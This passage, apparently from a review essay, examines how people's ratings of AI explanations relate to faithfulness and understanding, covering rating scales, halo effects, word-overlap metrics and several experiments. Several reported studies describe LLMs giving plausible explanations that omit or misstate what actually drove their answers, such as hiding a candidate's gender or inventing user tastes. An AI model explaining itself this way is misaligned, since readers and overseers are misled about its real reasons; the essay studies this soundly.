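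The correlation between perceived predictability and the number of correct predictions was practically zero (0.05). People felt that the program was more predictable after seeing heatmaps than after seeing bar charts, though both displayed the same numbers and the format made no detectable difference to their predictions. When Schuff and colleagues added random noise to the word scores, people made more mistakes but rated the program as no less predictable. The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth. Unlike with coloured shapes, participants had their own opinions about whether a review sounded positive, and may have mistaken these for knowledge of the program.

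One result supports the scale. In a statistical model that also included trust, other ratings and time spent, higher perceived predictability was associated with somewhat more correct predictions, and higher trust with fewer. People who gave high predictability ratings also tended to report high trust, so the two associations may cancel out in the simple correlation between perceived predictability and correct predictions. Perceived predictability may therefore contain some information about performance, but a researcher could hardly use that score alone to identify the people who predict well.

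### One general impression behind many items

The perceived predictability scale has three subscales, which measure whether people have seen enough of the system, whether it behaves consistently, and whether they can tell what it will do. In the first study, the subscales correlated at around 0.9. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) reports a similar pattern for explanations that describe what would have changed an outcome. People found explanations satisfying when they also rated them as complete, consistent, feasible and trustworthy.

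A simple model shows how this can happen even if people barely distinguish between the questions. Let g be a person's general impression of an explanation, and suppose that her answer to item j is

rⱼ = λⱼg + eⱼ

Here λⱼ is how strongly item j reflects the general impression g, and eⱼ is everything specific to that item, including chance. If g and the answers all have a variance of 1, and the specific parts are unrelated to g and to each other, the correlation between items j and k is λⱼλₖ. When every λ is 0.8, every pair of items correlates at 0.64, whether the items are about completeness, trust or usefulness. Factor analysis will then find one factor, but it cannot show whether g is a sound judgement of quality, a liking for the writing style or something else. When an overall impression influences people's judgements of separate qualities, psychologists call this a halo effect.

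High correlations between ratings of different qualities don't prove a halo effect, because the qualities may really occur together. For example, a careful writer will often produce explanations that are both clearer and more complete. To tell which is true, researchers need explanations that differ in one quality at a time, such as a complete explanation and the same text with a relevant reason removed.

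People can also give distinct ratings when the questions are about different things. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), participants chose products or hotels and rated the clarity of the explanations, their satisfaction with what they had chosen and the difficulty of choosing. These ratings passed the standard statistical tests of distinctness. But these qualities are easy to tell apart, since someone can like a hotel and dislike the text that recommended it. Clarity and faithfulness are harder to separate, because readers can see whether an explanation is clear but not whether it is faithful.

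### Answering habits and Cronbach's alpha

Answers to the items may be correlated partly because of acquiescence, a tendency to agree with statements whatever their content. Researchers can partly offset it by including items where agreement is unfavourable. The draft Explanation Satisfaction Scale had one such item, about irrelevant details, but Hoffman and colleagues removed it. Agreement is now favourable on every item in that scale, as it is in the XEQ and perceived predictability scales, so a person who agrees with everything gets a high score.

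The usual measure of internal consistency does not detect this problem. Cronbach's alpha is

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σsᵢ²/s²)

where k is the number of items, sᵢ² is the variance of the answers to item i, and s² is the variance of people's total scores. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If people who score high on one item also score high on the others, the totals vary more and alpha moves towards 1. Researchers commonly accept values above 0.7.

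Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with items regardless of their content, can raise alpha. Suppose eight items have nothing in common except this tendency, which accounts for a fifth of the variance of each. The items will correlate at 0.2, and alpha will be 0.67. With 18 such items, alpha will be 0.82, which most researchers would call good, although the questionnaire measures only a readiness to agree. The alphas for XEQ (0.956) and for perceived predictability in its first study (0.961) are higher, so acquiescence alone probably doesn't explain them, but we can't tell from alpha how much it contributes.

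People also use the same scale differently, with some preferring the extremes and others staying near the middle. When Schuff and colleagues interviewed people about their answers, some described themselves as neutral but had chosen 5 out of 7, so the team added a verbal label to every point of the scale. Rossberg and colleagues' focus groups found the words "trust" and "reasonable" too ambiguous, and the team rephrased the items.

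Answering habits distort results less in an experiment that assigns people to explanations at random. Both groups should then contain about the same mix of habits, so a difference between their average ratings still reflects the explanations. When a study compares different kinds of people, their habits may differ too. In Abarca and colleagues' study, novices mostly chose "agree" or "strongly agree", while experts' answers varied more. The experts may have noticed real shortcomings, or they may be more reluctant to agree strongly with anything.

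Random assignment does not remove demand characteristics, which are features of a study that suggest to participants what answers the researchers hope for. Hoffman and colleagues' eight volunteers were students and junior researchers at the institute where the lead author worked, and the explanations they rated differed obviously in quality, so they could probably guess which ones were supposed to score well. Nobody measured whether this affected their ratings, and any effect would be hard to separate from an honest preference.

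### Why a weak correlation can mislead

These problems mostly make a questionnaire look better than it is. Random error can have the opposite effect, because it pulls the correlation between two measures towards zero. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, then

observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

For example, suppose that researchers measure felt understanding with a single question whose reliability is 0.4, and demonstrated understanding with a prediction test whose reliability is 0.7. If the true correlation is 0.5, they should expect to observe 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.7), or about 0.26. They might dismiss felt understanding as unrelated to what people can do, when much of the problem was a poor question. A weak observed correlation is therefore not by itself proof that a rating is invalid. (For anyone who has to use that single question as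 it stands, the 0.26 is still the figure that matters.)

The same formula helps to interpret the correlation of 0.05 in the restaurant study. The perceived predictability scale had an alpha of 0.87 there, so unreliable ratings cannot be the main reason the correlation is so low. The prediction test may have been less reliable, but even if its reliability was only 0.4, the corrected correlation is still below 0.1. Sampling error could hide a stronger relationship. With 200 participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.19, and correcting the upper end gives 0.32. Under these assumptions, a modest true relationship is possible, but a strong one is unlikely.

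### A current example: explaining fake reviews

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM-written explanations with word highlighting for spotting fake product reviews. The researchers first interviewed ten people about how they recognise a fake. The interviewees distrusted long, detailed reviews and constant praise, for example, and trusted plain language and a balance of good and bad points. The researchers put these cues into a prompt that asked ChatGPT to classify each review and give reasons. They then used a second prompt to have ChatGPT turn its reasons into a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language" for shoppers.

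The highlighting marked the words that had influenced a different classifier's decision. For each of six reviews, 166 online participants saw both explanations side by side and answered a series of questions about which was better. The team coded the answers from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (LLM text much better).

| Quality | Average preference |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Understandability | 1.31 |
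| Trust | 1.22 |
| Decision support | 1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Lower mental effort | 0.83 |

Participants clearly preferred the LLM texts. Naveed and colleagues' significance tests treat all 996 sets of answers as independent, though each person gave six. If each person were counted only once, the smallest preference would still be more than eight standard errors from zero. In open comments, participants also called the texts clear and easy to follow, and often found the highlighting arbitrary.

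The participants may not have made six separate judgements. Satisfaction and understandability correlated at 0.99, and trust and decision support at 0.96. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that the qualities failed the tests of distinctness and mention halo effects as a likely reason. Mental effort was the exception and correlated only weakly with the other qualities, at 0.21 to 0.35. But the mental effort questions were also the only ones on which choosing the LLM text counted against it, because they asked which explanation was *more* demanding. A participant who kept clicking on the same side would have lowered these correlations, so the wording may explain part of the apparent distinctness.

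The comparison also changed many things at once. The LLM texts were bulleted lists of reasons in a separate box, while the highlighted reviews appeared in lower case without punctuation. The two explanations described different classifiers. The comparison included no LLM explanation written without the interview cues, so the results cannot show that the cues made a difference.

The "decision support" score is based on statements such as "The explanation helped me make a better decision", and the researchers did not score any decisions. ChatGPT had classified all six reviews correctly, so the study could not test whether its persuasive texts would also have led people to accept a wrong answer. Some of the reasons might help a shopper. For example, one text points out that the reviewer calls a toy both a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son, which anyone can check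 against the review. But the participants could not tell whether this contradiction caused ChatGPT to call the review fake.

Naveed and colleagues say they did not assess faithfulness, which they consider neither necessary nor sufficient for helping people make sense of a decision. Their prompt aimed to mirror users' reasoning instead of the classifier's internal logic. That aim is reasonable if the explanations help shoppers recognise fake reviews, but showing this would require testing how well shoppers recognise them. The interviewees' cues were not always right. One had believed a fake review because its English was plain and repetitive, and assumed that nobody would pay for such writing. Explanations based on shoppers' ideas about fake reviews will tend to sound sensible to other shoppers, even where those ideas are wrong.

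## Studies that compare explanations with a reference

The shoppers who preferred ChatGPT's reasons for calling a review fake had nothing to check those reasons against. In other studies, researchers use a reference explanation as the standard for judging others. Some calculate how closely an explanation matches the reference. Others collect ratings and check whether the explanations that match the reference also get the highest ratings. The meaning of a match depends on where the reference came from.

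### Four sources of a reference

A human-written rationale is a person's account of why an answer is right, written after reading the input and the answer, so an explanation that matches it agrees with people. A verified solution is a worked answer that experts or software have checked, so a match is evidence of factual correctness. Some systems also record the rule or path they followed, and an explanation that matches this record is faithful. Where no record exists, researchers can intervene by changing part of the input, rerunning the model and inferring from the outputs which parts mattered. Comparing an explanation with these results also tests faithfulness, but the results are only an estimate that depends on which changes the researchers try and how often they run the model.

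The four can differ on the same explanation. Suppose the screening program is model A, which developers wrote by hand to reject certain postcodes and ignore experience. It rejects the applicant with two years of experience, and its explanation is "too little experience".

| Reference | What it contains | Does "too little experience" match? |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written rationale | A recruiter's note that the applicant is a year short | Yes |
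| Verified solution | The job requires three years and the applicant has two | Yes |
| Record of the rule | Reject any application from a listed postcode | No |
| Intervention | A new postcode changes the outcome, an extra year does not | No |

A researcher who compared the explanation with the recruiter's note would give it full marks, but one who compared it with the program's code would give it none. The scores would be reversed for the applicant with six years of experience whose dates the model misread.

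Records of a system's reasons exist mainly for simple systems, such as hand-written rules or recommenders that log their steps. An LLM's developers can inspect every number in its computation, but those numbers are not a list of reasons. The LLM's reasoning trace can't serve as the record either, because it may itself be unfaithful. The two sets of rating studies below that have such a record therefore use LLMs to explain a different system.

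### Word overlap

When researchers have human-written rationales, they often score new explanations by counting shared words. BLEU, a score from machine translation, is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where p₁ is the share of the new text's words that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for pairs of adjacent words, and p₃ and p₄ are the shares for sequences of three and four. BP is a penalty for texts shorter than the reference.

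Suppose the recruiter's reference is "the applicant has too little experience". The text "the applicant has too much experience" is false, but it shares five of its six words with the reference, three of its five pairs of adjacent words, two of its four triples and one of its three sequences of four, which gives it a BLEU score of 0.54. "She worked in this field for only two years" gives the recruiter's reason in different words and scores 0. A text that gave the postcode as the reason would also score about 0, so the score cannot distinguish a valid paraphrase from a different reason.

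*Evaluating Subjective Cognitive Appraisals of Emotions from Large Language Models* (Zhan, Ong and Li, 2023) shows how poorly this can work with real texts. Two linguistics students read Reddit posts about COVID-19 and judged how each writer saw the situation, for example how far the writer held other people responsible. They answered on a scale from 1 to 9 and explained each answer. Both students did the whole task for 40 posts.

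The students' reasons for the same question about the same post had a BLEU score of 0.042, while reasons for the same question about *different* posts scored higher, at 0.060. ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, was also higher for different posts, at 0.261 compared with 0.253. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so synonyms can count as similar. It was higher for the same post, but only by 0.357 to 0.336. Some of the low overlap may reflect real disagreement, since the students' numerical answers differed by 1.7 points on average. But a metric that gives higher scores to reasons about different posts cannot be a good measure of quality.

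The scores were also nearly the same for two LLMs whose reasons human raters judged very differently. Reasons from ChatGPT had a BLEU score of 0.044, and those from Alpaca-7B, a much weaker model, had 0.040. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters gave ChatGPT's reasons 0.85 for usefulness and Alpaca's 0.51.

### Raters who see the reference

Because people recognise paraphrases, researchers can show raters the reference and ask them to compare the explanation with it. Raters then mostly judge how similar the two are, rather than how good the explanation seems on its own. They may therefore mark down a true reason that the reference leaves out.

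Judging similarity is the right task if the reference is a record of what happened. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave the LLM GPT-4o a reference built from a simulated agent's known rules and told it to rank explanations for correctness only by how faithfully they restated the facts in that reference. Explanations could add information if it didn't contradict those facts. The ranks therefore give some evidence of how faithful the explanations were to the agent's rules.

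Ratings from people who have the reference cannot show how convincing an explanation will be to users, who will not have it.

### Comparing LLM texts with human ones

Researchers can mix human-written rationales with LLM-written ones and have people rate all of them, instead of showing raters the human-written rationale as the standard. Zhan and colleagues did this with 108 of the students' reasons and 65 from each LLM. Two crowdworkers rated each text without knowing who had written it. ChatGPT scored higher than the students for factuality (0.84 to 0.73) and usefulness (0.85 to 0.72). The two were level on relevance, and the students scored slightly higher on whether the reason justified the numerical answer (0.95 to 0.93).

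Two features of the comparison favoured ChatGPT. The researchers used only cases in which three LLMs all gave numerical answers within one point of a student's, so raters never saw ChatGPT explain an answer far from the student's. Its reasons were also twice as long as the students' and followed the wording of the posts more closely, and Zhan and colleagues suggest that this raised its scores. "Factuality" meant that the reason reflected what the post said. The raters had no information about why ChatGPT chose its numerical answer.

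LLM texts do not always win by being longer. *Writing Better Software Explanations* (2026) describes work by Li and colleagues in which LLM explanations could be preferable to those of experts, often because they were more concise. The same review reports a finding by Kabir and colleagues that sets preference against factual correctness. LLM answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, often contained incorrect information, yet users sometimes still preferred them because they were well written. (*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) also sets people's helpfulness ratings against whether the answers were right.)

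The human-written explanations may also be poor references. CoS-E is a well-known collection of explanations that crowdworkers wrote for common-sense questions, and *REV* (2022) describes many of them as noisy or uninformative. An LLM's explanation can be better than these without being good. Even so, *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) found that people got less use out of explanations from T5, an older language model, than out of crowdsourced ones.

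A deeper objection would remain even with better writers. A fixed reference describes one route to an answer, and the model may have taken another. For example, two correct solutions to a geometry problem can share no steps. If the reference gives one and the model used the other, the model would lose marks for describing its own work accurately. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to gold labels concerned cases where the model was wrong, but this one also applies when the model is right.

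LLMs make the problem worse because a model may not reach its answer the same way on every run. Herrewijnen and colleagues say that tests of faithfulness should allow for this variation rather than treat one run as definitive. They also point out that asking a model to explain itself can change its answer. A reference for an LLM's reasons would therefore have to be specific to a model and prompt and cover many runs, so nobody can write one in advance by reading the question.

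### Film recommendations with a known path

Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, avoided this difficulty by explaining a film recommender that records its path through a network of facts about users, films, actors and genres. In one case it started from a user who had watched *Interstellar*, went to the genre "drama film", and arrived at *Dark Water*. The path shows how the system reached the film, but not why it favoured that path over others.

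An LLM, gpt-oss 120b, then wrote explanations of 989 recommendations. The researchers gave it 18 prompts, which varied in what they said about the reader's expertise, whether they included up to 20 films from the user's history, whether they included the path, and whether they asked for an explanation that would make the system more transparent. When a prompt contained nothing about the user's tastes, the LLM invented some, referring to films the user had supposedly watched or a genre the user supposedly liked. Two other LLMs did the same.

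People rated explanations from five of the 18 prompts. Wardatzky and colleagues recruited 234 participants online and kept the 216 who passed the attention checks. Each participant saw eight explanations, all from the same prompt, and rated six statements about each one on a scale from 1 to 5. The statements covered satisfaction, transparency, understanding why the film appeared, persuasiveness, the quality of the recommendation, and whether the explanation would help identify wrong recommendations. Fourteen LLMs also rated the explanations, and the table gives the averages across all six statements.

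| What the writing LLM received, besides the film's title | People | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Lay reader, request for transparency | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Lay reader, request for transparency, user's history | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| Lay reader, user's history | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| User's history | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| Path | 3.12 | 2.61 |

People gave the highest ratings to the explanations in the top row, although the LLM that wrote them had neither the user's history nor the path. Any claims in them about the user's tastes or the reason for the recommendation were therefore guesses. The only explanations in the table that were written with access to the path got the lowest ratings.

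The top row leads the next three by only 0.06 to 0.14 points, so the half-point gap between top and bottom is more important. That gap does not show that people prefer invented reasons to true ones of the same quality, because the path explanations were also the shortest of all 18 kinds, with an average of one sentence and about 28 words. Across the explanations that people rated, longer texts tended to get higher ratings (a rank correlation of 0.46), and so did texts that were harder to read. Researchers therefore cannot use these data to separate the effect of length from the effect of content. "You watched a drama, and this is a drama" is also a weak reason, even when it is accurate. To isolate the effect of truth, researchers would have to vary only the correctness of the explanations, which is closer to the approach of Baer and colleagues.

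Participants had little chance of checking the facts, because they were judging recommendations made for strangers while imagining that the film lists were their own. The prompt for the LLM judges showed three films from the user's history. Even if participants saw the same three, an explanation could mention a fourth, and they would not know whether the user had watched it. They also could not learn the path from the explanation itself. Wardatzky and colleagues acknowledge that people might spot false statements more easily in explanations of their own recommendations. For example, someone who has never seen a western will notice being called a fan of westerns. But she still would not know which of the films she had watched led to the recommendation, so she could judge factual correctness better, but not faithfulness.

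Of the six statements, participants agreed most with "The explanation would help me to identify when the recommendations are wrong", which averaged 3.78. They had little way of knowing this, and many of the explanations contained invented details. They also disagreed with each other most about this statement. Their ratings of it were closely related to their ratings of the other qualities, which would fit a halo effect. The LLM judges rated it as a separate question and gave it an average below 3.

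The judges otherwise shared many of the participants' preferences. They put the path explanations last by an even wider margin, and they also gave higher ratings to longer and denser texts. Among the LLMs, Grok 4.1 Fast gave ratings closest to the participants', with a rank correlation of 0.41. This agreement isn't evidence that the participants were right, because the judges didn't have the path either.

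Raters within each of the five groups also agreed only slightly more than they would by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.04 and 0.11 in each group. Averages over many raters are more stable, but one person's rating of one explanation is very weak evidence about that explanation here.

### A simulated rescue team

Zhang and colleagues tested what explanations enabled people to do, which the film study did not. They also had an even better reference for the explanations, because they wrote the system's rules themselves. In their simulation, a medic and an engineer move through a grid of 20 rooms, where the engineer clears rubble and the medic rescues victims. Under the "rescue" rules, they deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them. Under the "search" rules, they explore every room first. Under a third set,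 they ignore both and follow a fixed route. A program can use these rules to generate a correct explanation of any move.

The researchers wanted to explain agents whose rules nobody knows, so their method uses only observed behaviour. It trains a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to imitate the agent. An LLM then turns the questions that led to a particular move into a short text, called the "tree" explanation below. The comparison method gives the LLM examples of situations and moves instead, which produces the "examples" explanation.

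An expert checked by hand whether each of GPT-4's explanations identified the agent's strategy. Some moves fitted both rescuing and searching. When the agent making such a move was actually searching, 90% of the explanations based on the decision tree identified this, but none of those based on examples did. The examples had not corrected an assumption in GPT-4's explanations that a rescue team would clear rubble as soon as it found it, whereas the tree had. When searching agents were heading for a distant room, the explanations based on the tree identified the strategy 90% of the time but the specific destination only 25% of the time.

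Twenty-nine participants, mostly university students, then did two tasks. In one, they watched an agent move, predicted its next move, read an explanation and predicted again. In the other, they compared two explanations and said on a five-point scale which was more helpful for understanding the agent. Besides the tree and examples explanations, the study included a plain list of the tree's questions, and explanations by a human expert, which the researchers intended as an upper bound on quality.

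| Tree explanation compared with | Correct predictions | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Examples explanation | More with the tree explanation | No significant difference |
| List of the tree's questions | More with the tree explanation | People preferred the tree explanation |
| Expert's explanation | No significant difference | People preferred the expert's |
| No explanation | More with the tree explanation | Not compared |

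People's preferences matched their performance only for the list of questions. They found the examples about as helpful as the tree explanations but predicted much better with the tree explanations. They liked the expert's explanations more but predicted no better with them. Someone who collected only preferences would have chosen the expert's explanations and seen no reason to choose the tree explanations over the examples.

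The odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times as high with the tree explanations as with the alternatives they outperformed. (The main text and the appendix assign the three figures to different comparisons, so it is unclear which comparison showed the largest difference.) The finding of no difference from the expert is weaker because it rests on only 16 cases in which one explanation led to a correct prediction and the other did not, too few to rule out a moderate advantage for either.

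The raters in the preference task could also see what the agent did next, which most readers can't. If an explanation said that the medic was going to rescue a victim and the medic then walked past, they could notice. In interviews afterwards, some participants said they had realised that an examples explanation did not fit the agent's strategy, but had still rated it as equal or better because it could have been true of an agent with a different strategy. They were judging whether the explanation was possible, although the question was whether it helped them understand *this* agent.

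Correct predictions can also come with incorrect explanations. When GPT-4 itself predicted the moves of agents on the fixed route, it got 65% right with the examples method, but only 5% of its explanations identified the strategy. It had detected that the agents moved north and south, but not the reason.

Participants also marked statements they thought were false or illogical. Zhang and colleagues found no significant link between the marked errors and the actual errors, and conclude that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations (false information that an LLM presents as fact). Their data are too limited to support such a firm conclusion. The odds ratio was 1.62, where 1 means no link, and its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.26 to 10, so people could be very poor or quite good at finding errors.

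*Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by the same group, gives the claim some support. Its 40 participants answered a total of 1,106 questions about which of two explanations was more helpful. Half of the examples explanations contained an invented fact or faulty reasoning, but these errors did not significantly reduce how often participants preferred them to the tree explanations. Either participants missed the errors or they noticed and did not mind, and their preferences alone cannot show which. In the 2025 study, errors in the tree explanations did lower people's preference for them in one of three comparisons.

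The two studies had different results for other preferences. In the 2023 study, people preferred the tree explanations to the examples explanations but did not prefer the expert's to the tree explanations. In the 2025 study, they had no significant preference between the tree and examples explanations but did prefer the expert's. The 2023 analysis may have overstated the certainty of its results, because its test assumes independent answers and each person gave about 28. The studies also used different response scales. Still, the different results from two similar studies in the same simulation are a reason for caution about any single preference result.

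The 2023 study also suggests why people might miss a false strategy. Ten participants discussed the agents' moves with the LLM, and they, too, often assumed that the agents would clear rubble immediately. When the writer and reader of an explanation share a mistaken expectation, an explanation based on it will sound right to the reader.

A record of how the decision tree chose a move also does not necessarily show how the agent chose it, because the two can choose the same move for different reasons. They chose the same move between 83% and 100% of the time in the rescue simulation, and about 75% and 78% of the time in two other simulated games. Zhang and colleagues explained only moves on which the two agreed. In the rescue simulation, the hand-written rules made it possible to check whether the reasons differed. For a neural network with no known rules, an explanation could match the tree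 exactly and still be unfaithful to the network. Zhang and colleagues accept this and argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful.

### Changing the input

When an LLM explains its own answer, researchers can come closest to a record of what influenced the answer by changing the input and checking whether the answer changes. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) begins with a case much like the screening model. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a man of 54 and a woman of 26. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 runs. Its explanations often cited age, personality and skills, but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. In one explanation, it wrote that her age probably gave her valuable experience.

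Matton and colleagues turn this kind of test into a score. They divide a question into concepts, such as the candidates' ages or genders, and estimate two quantities for each. The causal effect of a concept C in a question x is

CE(x, C) = average over new values c′ of D(P(answer | x with c′) ‖ P(answer | x))

Here P is the model's distribution of answers over many runs, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and increases the more they differ. The explanation-implied effect, EE, is the share of the model's explanations that imply the concept mattered, averaged over the original and altered questions. The faithfulness score for the question is the correlation between CE and EE across its concepts. The score is high if the model mostly cites the concepts that change its answers.

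For the screening example, suppose an LLM rejects the application in 90% of runs. It rejects the application in 20% of runs with a new postcode, 88% with an extra year of experience, and 90% with a different hobby. The causal effects are about 1.36 for the postcode and nearly 0 for the other two. If every explanation cites experience and none mentions the postcode or the hobby, the correlation is −0.5.

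The researchers applied the method to three LLMs from 2024 or earlier and collected 50 responses to each version of a question. They used 30 questions designed to bring out social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. On the bias questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On the medical questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. All six scores have wide intervals; GPT-3.5's on the bias questions runs from 0.42 to 1.00. The intervals overlap within each set of questions, so the scores don't establish which model was most faithful. They suggest that the explanations included some information about what influenced the models' answers but omitted much of it.

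The individual cases are more informative. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, where the low-income man asks for help with measurements. It then asks which man is generally incompetent. All three models almost always answered that this was undetermined, and the two GPT models explained that the situation was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, those two models often chose the man who asked for help. The mention of wealth had contributed to their refusal to choose, probably because of safety training, but their explanations omitted this. Their stated reason was true, since the question is ambiguous, and a sensible person would probably have given the same one. As with "too little experience", the omission could be found only through an intervention.

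In a medical example, a cheerleader collapses at practice and refuses food and fluids in hospital. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but none of Claude's explanations mentioned it, and all of them cited her vital signs, which had much less effect. A doctor reading one of these explanations would see relevant medical evidence and have little reason to rate it badly.

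Matton and colleagues did not ask anyone to rate the explanations, so their scores cannot show whether readers prefer the faithful ones. A study that did collect ratings could use the scores as a reference, but they would contain some errors. Another LLM, GPT-4o, identifies the concepts, rewrites the questions and decides which concepts an explanation cites, and it sometimes makes mistakes. Correlated concepts can also distort the scores. If a job application gives both the years of experience and the dates of each job, the model being explained can get the same information from either, so changing one may have no effect even though experience affects its answer.

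The correlation can also be nearly meaningless when nothing in the input has much effect. For Claude, all three concepts in the bake sale question had a causal effect of 0.03, and its faithfulness score for that question was 0.45, with an interval from −0.18 to 1.00. The results also come from models that the researchers had prompted to reason step by step before answering. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that asking for an explanation can change the answer, so the same concepts may matter more or less when the model answers directly.

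More recent work with interventions is somewhat more favourable to self-explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that self-explanations helped other LLMs predict how a model would answer altered questions. For the best-performing models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But in a dilemma about whether a car should swerve to avoid pedestrians, one model's choice no longer fitted its stated reason after the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same question.

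## Experiments with degraded or empty explanations

The film study could not separate the effect of faithfulness on ratings from the effect of length, but an experiment can. Researchers make an explanation less faithful without changing anything else, then assign people at random to rate one of the two versions. If ratings measure faithfulness, the less faithful version should get lower ratings.

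As derived earlier, ratings cannot reflect a loss of faithfulness that participants cannot detect. An experiment with degraded explanations is therefore informative only if participants have some chance of noticing the loss, for instance by using many explanations and seeing what the model does each time.

Other researchers remove the content of an explanation but keep its form. These experiments test whether ratings fall when information is missing, which is more relevant to understanding than to faithfulness.

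### Heatmaps that point to the wrong place

Baer and colleagues showed people a series of wavy lines and asked them to predict whether an AI would put each line in Class A or Class B. There was no real AI. The researchers generated each line by adding a random walk, which wanders up and down in small chance steps, to a single feature that took up 15% of the line's length. The line belonged to Class A if the feature was a peak and Class B if it was a valley. The feature was hard to find by eye because its position varied and the random walk produced bumps of about the same size.

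A heatmap over the line marked the important part without showing whether it was a peak or a valley, so participants still had to work out the rule. The researchers varied the heatmap's faithfulness by sliding it sideways, so that it overlapped the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Its colours, smoothness and amount of visual noise stayed the same.

Two hundred people with at least a bachelor's degree took part, about 50 for each level of overlap. They made 20 practice predictions and saw the AI's answer after each one, then made 20 test predictions without feedback. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used and rated five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale.

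| Overlap with the true region | Correct test predictions | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. Performance was clearly worse at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with a 95% interval from a loss of 15 percentage points to a gain of 2. Performance differed little between 70% and 55%, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a further drop of 10 points or more.

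The averages hide a split. With a fully faithful heatmap, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test predictions right, while many others did no better than guessing. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Shifting the heatmap seems to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, instead of making everyone slightly worse. (Working out how to predict it was not the same as being able to state the rule. Of the 23 good predictors, 12 named the right pattern, 9 named a wrong one and 2 reported none.)

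The ratings fell too, but by less. With the fully faithful heatmap, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% at 70% overlap and 37% at 55% overlap. For groups of this size, the 95% interval for the drop from 59% to 37% runs from about 3 to 41 points, so the change probably did lower the ratings, but it is hard to say by how much.

How much this matters depends on what the ratings are for. A researcher choosing between the best and worst heatmaps would probably have picked the right one from the ratings. But a researcher who had only the worst heatmap might well have thought it modestly good news that more than a third of users felt they understood the AI, even though users' predictions were barely better than chance.

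### Do the people who feel they understand predict better?

A rating could also be useful if it identified which people had understood. Baer and colleagues checked this by correlating each person's ratings with their share of correct predictions. The five rating items correlated with each other at 0.65 to 0.83, but their correlations with accuracy, averaged over the four groups, were at most 0.24. The correlations with accuracy were 0.28 to 0.43 in the group that saw fully faithful heatmaps and mostly near zero in the others.

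Baer and colleagues suggest that people's ratings reflect their ability mainly when explanations are fully correct. That would make ratings less useful, since researchers most need them when they don't know whether the explanations are correct. The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the raw correlations suggest, because people in the two lowest groups hardly differed in real skill, so the ratings had little to reflect.

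People who guess on all 20 questions will get 10 right on average, and their scores, as a share of the 20, will have a standard deviation of about 0.11. The actual standard deviations were 0.131 at 70% overlap and 0.125 at 55%, so most of the differences between people in these groups were luck. As a rough estimate, the reliability of the prediction scores was 0.85 at full overlap, 0.67 at 85%, 0.3 at 70% and 0.2 at 55%. By the formula for unreliable measures, a link as strong as the one at full overlap would show up in the two lowest groups as a correlation of only 0.14 to 0.25. With 50 people, a correlation that small is hard to distinguish from zero.

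The 85% group is more informative because its prediction scores were reasonably reliable, so the same link should have produced correlations of about 0.25 to 0.38. Only one item, on how helpful the explanations were, reached 0.25, and most of the others were near zero. This is some evidence that a slightly wrong heatmap weakens the link between felt and demonstrated understanding, but it comes from 51 people and an analysis that the researchers call exploratory.

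They also split the fully faithful group into people who got at least 80% right and people who got less. Ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.21 to 0.33 in the higher-scoring subgroup and −0.15 to 0.10 in the lower-scoring one. The same problem applies here, since many people in the lower-scoring subgroup were guessing. Each subgroup also had fewer than 30 people.

Another limit is that the AI's rule was also the rule that generated the data, so a heatmap on the right spot was correct about both the AI and the task. An AI's rule can differ from the correct rule for the task, as it does for the screening model. Baer and colleagues' participants may have given lower ratings because the heatmap misdescribed the AI or because it didn't help them sort the lines, and this experiment can't distinguish between these reasons. The researchers propose a follow-up in which the AI sometimes follows a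 wrong rule and the explanation is either faithful to the AI or correct about the task.

All four groups had a heatmap, so the results do not show whether a badly placed one is worse than none. Participants had also used 40 heatmaps, with feedback on 20, before they rated anything, which gave them far more evidence than someone has after reading a single LLM explanation. An unfaithful LLM explanation also usually gives a sensible reason that differs from the real one, whereas the badly placed heatmaps pointed only slightly to one side.

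### Explanations with no content

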